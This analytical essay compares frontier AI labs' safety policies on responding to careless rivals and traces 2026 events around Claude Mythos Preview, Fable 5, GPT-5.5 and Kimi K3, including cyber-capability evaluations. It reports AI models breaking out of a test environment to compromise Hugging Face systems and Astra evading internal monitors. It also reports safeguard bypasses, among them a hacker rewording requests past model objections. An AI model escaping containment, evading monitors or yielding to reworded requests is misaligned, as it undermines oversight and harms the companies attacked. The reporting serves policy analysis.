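In every area its policy covers, Google can accept a lower level of security against theft than it recommends if that level matches what other developers use for similar models. The argument for matching competitors is stronger for theft than for public release, because thieves gain little by stealing a model's weights if they can easily steal equivalent ones elsewhere. But the same reasoning lets each company justify weak security by citing the others, and a thief who wants a particular model will still benefit from that weakness.

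Google also thinks some safeguards have little value unless the whole field adopts them. It recommends RAND's security level 4, the second highest, for a model that could automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, but stresses that all frontier developers would have to adopt that level.

Google's passages about rivals contain no conditions like OpenAI's. Google doesn't have to confirm a rival's weaknesses rigorously or keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. In one of its examples the rival's safeguards are weaker than Google's, but that is only an illustration. Google also doesn't have to announce that it has relied on a rival's weaknesses, so outsiders might never learn that a competitor's model had affected a decision.

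### One careless rival under four policies

Suppose a company releases a closed model with filters that stop only 60% of dangerous requests. Its competitors have equally capable models ready to release, with filters that stop 95%. The next table compares what the competitors could do if the released model helps novices make a known biological weapon, and if it can automate AI research.

| Policy | Known biological weapon | Automated AI research | Who must be told |
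|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Could lower its safeguards | Could lower its safeguards | The public and the US government |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Could lower its safeguards but must stay above the rival's | Could use the same clause, but would normally halt development until it had defined adequate safeguards | The public |
| Google, April 2026 | Could count its own release as adding less risk | Could match the rival's security against theft, but has no similar rule for other safeguards | Its own reviewers, and governments if it finds a serious danger that it has not dealt with |
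| Anthropic, July 2026 | Plans to keep ASL-3 safeguards | Has no duty to delay unless it is clearly ahead | Its board, the Trust and the public, if marginal risk plays a major role |

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could not have loosened its safeguards in either case, because one commercial rival with poor filters is not an extreme emergency. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the answer would depend on whether the rival's model already gave attackers everything that Meta's would. If the rival's filters reliably stopped the attackers, Meta's model might still be the only one that enabled the attack.

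Each company would also find it hard to judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside. OpenAI may therefore struggle to confirm a rival's position as rigorously as its policy requires. That would protect its safeguards in practice, unless commercial pressure led it to accept weaker evidence.

The companies would also respond on different schedules. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release, so a full public explanation could appear months after the decision. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge a change but hasn't set a deadline for doing so. Neither company promises to warn the rival, which might be able to fix the problem within days.

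### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI released Astra, its most dangerous model, in September 2026, while the clause was in force. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reported early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Separately, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer.

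OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20 additional units of computing power for every 100 used to run them. A competitor that skipped this safeguard could run more experiments or charge less. A company in OpenAI's position might therefore be tempted to cite a rival's weaker safeguards.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and justified its release by arguing that OpenAI's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, cites a competitor's model as a reason to accept weaker safeguards.

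This is evidence that OpenAI could release a Critical model without publicly relying on the clause. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rival released an equally capable model without safeguards, because Anthropic had restricted access to its own hacking-capable model, Mythos Preview, earlier that year. OpenAI's reviewers may also have considered the baseline risk from other companies' models when they assessed Astra.

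Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

### Whether conditional promises make sense

Anthropic defends its new policy mainly by arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy.

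Whether a careful developer lowers the overall risk by continuing depends on how much it improves what others do. Suppose its rivals create a 10% chance of catastrophe and its own work would add 1 percentage point. It must then reduce its rivals' risk by more than 1 point. If its presence also makes rivals hurry, adding 0.5 points to their risk, its research and influence must reduce that risk by more than 1.5 points. A company can easily believe it has this much influence, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

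OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and some companies later introduced comparable filters for biological weapons. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic believes its example encouraged the other companies, although the order of events doesn't prove it. If Anthropic's example did encourage them, a first mover can lead other developers to become more cautious, not only less cautious.

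The same history also supports firm promises. Anthropic says its earlier policy forced it to develop better filters, because staff had to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. A promise that applies only when competitors are careful gives staff less reason to hurry, since the requirement may never take effect. Anthropic now relies partly on a published Frontier Safety Roadmap to create the same pressure, but it describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

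An unconditional promise is of little use if the company can't keep it. If nobody can yet build the security that a rule demands, the company has to either stop work or change the rule, and Anthropic changed it. Its defence of the change is therefore strongest for safeguards that are impossible or extremely expensive for one company, and much weaker for affordable ones, which Anthropic still plans to maintain unilaterally.

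Critics also object that, under clauses like OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier one, the company that benefits from weaker safeguards judges whether its rival is careless. Williams and colleagues at GovAI found that companies had not explained how they would make that judgement. An outside body could make it instead. Anthropic's recommendations come close to this. It thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough.

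### Comparisons under the law

Companies can't change their legal duties as freely as their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It has no clause for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. Under the framework, if the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not release it without further safeguards. The risks covered include incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, far below the threshold for severe harm in its Preparedness Framework.

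When OpenAI (2026) announced this second framework on 28 May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The clause on rivals therefore still applied to OpenAI's internal rules. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, which it was still using in September to assess Astra.

The EU Code does allow one kind of comparison with other models. A developer can do less work in some parts of its assessment if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, and the developer must have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, and the developer must not know of any difference between the two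 models that would increase the risk.

The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code treats this requirement as met for the developer's own models. A developer would seldom know as much about a competitor's closed model, so in practice it would mostly compare new models with its own older ones.

This rule is closer to the European railway principle GAMAB than to OpenAI's clause. Developers can save effort by showing that a new model is as safe as one with acceptable risks. A competitor's reckless release doesn't help them, because they can't use a dangerous model for the comparison.

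### Limits agreed among developers

In November 2026, OpenAI instead proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities (summarised by ai-today.org in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and said that its own pause had this effect.

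Clauses about rivals set out what a company may do after a competitor has been careless. An agreement between developers would be meant to reduce what a company loses by being careful. In the earlier example, a developer went ahead with a release it thought too dangerous because it stood to lose 12 by waiting. If its rivals also wait, it loses nothing by waiting, so it holds back even though its opinion of the danger hasn't changed.

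OpenAI did not specify the limits or what a developer would have to do to pass the first check. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI's own latest model, Astra, could have difficulty with that check. The company had reported in September that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to.

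Governments would probably have to take part. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by developers, together with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. Without some way to check compliance, each member would have to find out what its rivals are doing in private, a problem that OpenAI's clause already creates.

Anthropic was also moving towards limits on the pace of development. Its October roadmap treated the speed of research as a separate policy question from the release of dangerous models, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release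 of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei's essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes the company's own steps as voluntary. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause nine months earlier.

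## Rivals and regulators after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause, but six weeks later, on 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. It considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Rivals could copy the model's hacking ability, the limit on access, or both. Over the next three months, OpenAI offered hacking tools to vetted defenders, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, and a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw that model for more than two weeks.

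### Who got access

Anthropic's access programme for Mythos Preview started with twelve partners, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people less committed to using them safely. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

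Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that the company would instead rely on identity checks and other objective criteria. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quoted OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin telling reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

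The table covers both companies' releases up to June. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Developer's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 12 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Defenders need a head start, and safeguards are not ready |
| 14 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Legitimate defenders of any size should get such tools |
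| Late April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | Versions of existing safeguards should be sufficient |
| 7 May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Specialised work needs fewer refusals and stricter checks on users |
| 9 June | Anthropic's Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards | Its safeguards are now strong enough |
| 9 June | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners | Trusted defenders need fewer restrictions |

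Axios contrasted Anthropic's access for roughly 40 organisations with OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of people. The difference was smaller than it sounds because the thousands were joining OpenAI's wider programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and only those in its highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI was also sharing a weaker model, so its broader access doesn't prove that it was less careful.

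### What OpenAI copied

OpenAI almost certainly did not copy Mythos Preview's hacking capability. It announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Mythos Preview and released GPT-5.5 about nine days after that, which is too little time to train a frontier model in response. It had already rated GPT-5.4 High for hacking under its safety framework.

The restricted access also predated Anthropic's announcement, since OpenAI had introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. The announcement may have led OpenAI to expand the programme sooner or further, but OpenAI's post of 14 April doesn't mention Mythos Preview. Both companies had similar abilities to worry about, so they could have arrived at similar precautions separately.

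Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted different things. Anthropic withheld the whole model, even from people who wanted it for ordinary programming, while OpenAI let the public use GPT-5.5 and restricted only the versions with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5-Cyber was trained mainly to be more permissive than the public model, not much more capable. The public version refused to build a working attack on a known flaw. The version for verified defenders built one, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would also try the attack on a live target.

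If OpenAI had treated Anthropic's restraint as strong evidence of danger, it might have kept GPT-5.5 private too. In the cascade model, one refusal is enough to cancel out a follower's own good test results. But Anthropic had refused to release a different AI model with different safeguards, so its decision was weaker evidence about GPT-5.5 than a refusal is in the cascade model.

Anthropic then moved closer to OpenAI's approach. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it gave the public a protected version and trusted users a less restricted one. In October it replaced Project Glasswing's single list with three tiers of access that security teams could apply for. But Anthropic had already said in April that it wanted to release such models eventually and would set up a way to verify security professionals, so these changes don't show that it copied OpenAI.

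### How close the models were

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 came close to matching those abilities within weeks.

The best independent evidence comes from AISI, which tested both models on simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is an attack in 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published results for it alongside GPT-5.5's in *How fast is autonomous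 AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 therefore matched the earlier version and trailed the newer one. But with only ten attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI's shorter tasks don't separate the models well either, because both solved nearly all of the longest of them. The simulated networks were also easier than many real targets, since nobody was defending them and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

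Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch found that some people had called the two models equal because they looked at the earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

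On these figures, OpenAI was about four months of normal progress behind Anthropic. Defenders had less time than Anthropic expected, though GPT-5.5's safeguards still limited what the public could do with the model.

### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

Outsiders couldn't test Mythos Preview in April. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an early reaction that the claims seemed "overhyped", both for this reason and because Anthropic had not made clear how much humans had helped to find the flaws. Later sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many benchmarks and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe.

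The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence. Epoch published its review on 11 June, when GPT-5.5 had been public for only about seven weeks. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so its record is a poor guide to what would happen if people could use Mythos Preview without any.

Epoch answered the sceptics by distinguishing between finding a flaw and building an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw in an attack. It judged Mythos Preview a major advance in building exploits. Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into full control over what a program runs, which earlier models could rarely do.

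The evidence on how well Mythos Preview found software flaws was mixed. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla rated the model on a par with elite security researchers. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the programme, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

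Epoch concluded that the danger wasn't just hype, and that wide access would probably force defenders to fix flaws much faster. Others gave similar answers. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom critics had called alarmist, said he was "50/50" on the question but thought the less impressive benchmarks missed the point. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was roughly on trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that hacking abilities had still crossed a frightening threshold. A model can be on trend and still be dangerous, so evidence that Mythos Preview was on trend would not have shown that it was safe to release.

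### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing it because it felt "more confident" in its safeguards, and she did not cite rivals' models as a reason. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, since OpenAI already had a strong public model, but there is no direct evidence of this.

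Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened requests to Fable 5 and passed risky ones to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Requests were passed on in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. Its safety report on Fable 5 described breaking the safeguards against hacking as extremely difficult, though not impossible.

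Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. The next evening the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone.

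### "Widely available from other models"

Anthropic replied that night with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It believed that a particular report had prompted the order, and wrote that the capability described there was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5. It said other models could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

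This is the "already out there" argument applied to one weakness in a model's safeguards. If it is correct, the bypass had so far given attackers nothing they didn't already have, but it doesn't show how much more they could get with the same method or a better one. Anthropic said separately that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, though it expected someone to find one eventually.

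At first Anthropic named only GPT-5.5 and promised more details within a day. Its fuller results, published on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), showed that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic listed, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

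These results support the claim, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and did not say how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance it got. Confirming a flaw that someone has already pointed out is easier than finding it in a large program. The claim has some outside support from Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) has the fullest account of the day's calls). Epoch's review also makes the claim more plausible, because the Amazon report was mostly about finding flaws, which older models already did well, while Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits.

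Anthropic argued in its June statement that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. That comparison is reassuring only to the extent that those models are safe. Anthropic also warned that withdrawing models over such narrow weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases by every developer. That warning is a good reason to doubt that the government's standard was workable, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous Fable 5 was.

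### Why officials acted anyway

Officials judged the danger by the underlying model's capabilities, while Anthropic judged it by what the bypass had revealed. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

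This reasoning is not absurd. Suppose officials saw a 10% chance that the bypass could be extended to unlock most of the model's hacking abilities. A narrow bypass would always produce minor findings in its first days, and an extendable one might do so half the time. Minor findings would then lower their estimate from 10% to about 5%. Whether 5% justifies withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people depends on the harm an attack could do and how quickly Anthropic could detect and stop one.

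Officials also thought Anthropic was not taking the problem seriously. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. At least five companies besides Amazon had called senior officials.

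Trust between Anthropic and the government was already low. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had not raised this in discussions of the bypass.

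Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found the breadth of the order unprecedented and identified no clear reason for singling out Anthropic. Some people suspected retaliation because the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Sacks denied any connection. Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, yet the order applied only to Anthropic. Distrust of the company and the strength of its model probably each explain part of the difference in treatment.

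### How Fable 5 came back

The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations on 26 June. Fortune (2026) took the continued block on Fable 5 as a sign that officials were still wary of making the technology widely available, even with added limits. Officials apparently trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted safeguards on a model open to the public.

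The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and by its own account many weaker models would do the work it was trying to prevent. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, more computing power for testing, and quick reports of serious bypasses. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

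Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. One of the four proposed criteria is how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Under this industry standard, the same bypass would therefore score lower once several public models had gained the ability it unlocks. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily people can learn the method.

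### The government asks OpenAI to wait

In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

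OpenAI's plan now looked much like Anthropic's in April, but its motive was different. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company was limiting the release at the government's request, and that this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. In a memo, he wrote that this was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

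OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of caution spreading after Mythos Preview, and that caution reached OpenAI through the government. Officials had come to treat Mythos as the level above which a model needed their approval, and they applied that threshold to OpenAI, the next company to reach it. The order against Anthropic made their request for a limited release harder to refuse. One person told Axios that the arrangement was a licensing regime in practice, because no company would now defy the White House. But OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so it might have agreed to a limited release anyway.

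In the earlier formula for when a developer releases, the threat of an order lowers G, the gain from releasing, because the government might remove the product within days. It also lowers L, the loss from waiting, as long as rivals need the same approval. American developers could expect other American developers to need it, but not the Chinese companies whose open models were catching up.

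## The open release of Kimi K3

On 26 June 2026, while a US government order still kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline, the national security site Lawfare published *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). Uren called keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" because freely available open models had nearly caught up. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which press reports put level with the best American models. British and American government testers measured its hacking ability between the announcement and the release of its weights on 27 July, and their results help test Uren's argument.

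### The case against restricting Mythos

Uren's main evidence was an outside evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot released in late January. K2.5 did about as well on structured security tasks as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed models that were only one to two months older. Uren expected open models to keep improving and noted that users can easily remove the models' safeguards.

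Safeguards on closed models had not worked well either. Uren described a young man in Ethiopia who hacked at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. The two models flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he got past the objection by rewording his request. Uren thought the same man could now do this with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a user's own machine. Uren concluded that governments should tighten security and prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

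This is good evidence that restrictions can't prevent ordinary hacking. But the evaluation also found K2.5 worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Uren acknowledged this and treated the gap as temporary. Even a temporary gap gives defenders time to tighten security across government and industry, which Uren himself said would be hard.

### Reports that K3 had caught up

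K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest open models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests preferred its website code to that of every leading American model. K3 also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a broader ranking of text answers. Axios warned that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability.

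In *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, Gordon (2026) reported Moonshot's statement that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and cautioned that this claim still had to hold up. Later in the article, however, he called K3 a "Mythos-level model" that had arrived months ahead of schedule.

But a company that compares its product with Fable 5 on programming and office work learns little about how the product's hacking ability compares with that of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

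K3 did not quite match Fable 5 on general work either. It generally came behind in Moonshot's own benchmarks, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Mozilla put it 92 Elo points behind on a test of professional work, which means that graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time.

### What the government testers found

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their results a week after Moonshot's announcement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

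ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. A model earns credit for milestones such as crashing the program or changing its memory. The last and most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking until then. But K3 never achieved code execution, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

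The other test was "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had also used on Mythos Preview. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

The first two rows of the table come from Mozilla's collection of benchmarks, which the developers mostly ran themselves. The other rows come from the joint assessment.

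| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 88.3 | 88.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FrontierSWE (real software-engineering jobs) | 81.2 | 86.6 (Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench, code execution achieved | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average progress | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones", attempts completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best |

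K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public versions of those models have these safeguards switched on.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had deliberately left a way through it. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

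The result on code execution is firmer. K3 failed all 41 tasks, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if it could succeed on more than 7% of such tasks. But the institutes did not report results for a copy of K3 with extra training in hacking, like the one OpenAI built to test gpt-oss. Anyone with enough computing power can now try to make such a copy.

### Why general scores can mislead

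Most general benchmarks consist of separate tasks, so a model that fails one in ten still scores 90%. An attack is a series of steps, and failing one can end the whole attempt. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 93%. They would be only five points apart on a test of single steps, but the first would get 32 steps in a row right 52% of the time and the second only 10%.

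Developers also train their models to do what customers pay for. Moonshot reported that K3 did especially well on web searches and business tasks, and few customers need a model that can exploit a flaw in a browser to take control of it. Writing such an exploit requires precise knowledge of how a program arranges its memory, while people judge a web page mostly by whether it looks good and works.

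Even the average score on a hacking benchmark can mislead if the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not achieve the most dangerous outcome on any task. A developer or official who wants to know whether a capability is already available should therefore look at the result for that capability rather than the average.

### How far the danger was already out there

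K3 strengthened the "already out there" argument for some attacks but left it weak for others. If a closed model can break into a small, badly defended network 65% of the time with its safeguards off, and those safeguards stop nine in ten attackers, an attacker succeeds 6.5% of the time with the closed model and 10% of the time with K3. Against a well-built browser, the closed model would still succeed about 5% of the time, and K3 would not succeed at all.

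A developer with a model like K3 could therefore argue that releasing it would add little risk for weakly defended networks. The release would still have to meet the other conditions for adding no risk, and one of them, that attackers can switch easily, is doubtful because K3 is so large that most people would have to rent hardware to run it. A developer with a model like Mythos 5 could not use K3 to make this argument about exploits, because K3 gave attackers nothing comparable.

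Uren was right about the direction. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model a month earlier. Its average of 17 steps was close to the 16 that AISI reported in April for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model AISI had tested before Mythos Preview. The release of K3's weights therefore gave everyone about the same ability to attack networks as closed models had offered before Mythos, but without effective safeguards.

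He was wrong that the debate was moot. Moonshot published K3's weights 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and K3 was still much worse than the leading models at building exploits. Restricting Mythos had therefore given defenders at least 111 days with a tool that open models couldn't replace.

### The American debate over open weights

Within days, K3 had revived a debate in Washington about limiting Chinese models, Axios reported on 20 July. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios report, explains that officials had considered several limits the year before. One plan was for the Commerce Department to put Chinese developers on its Entity List, so that American companies would need a licence to use their technology. Another would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' safety and accepted liability for any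 incidents. Nothing came of these plans because some officials feared that they would hold back innovation, but several of those officials had since left.

According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were considering purchasing rules and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese AI without banning it outright. Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce once people could download the weights.

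The officials reportedly worried mostly about hidden backdoors, data handling and China's growing influence. The institutes' results don't settle those questions, because a model that is bad at hacking could still have a backdoor.

Officials also objected to how Moonshot had built K3. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models by training K3 on their output. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the distillation claim is true, the American companies' closed releases helped to produce their open competitor, and banning K3 would not stop another company from distilling American models.

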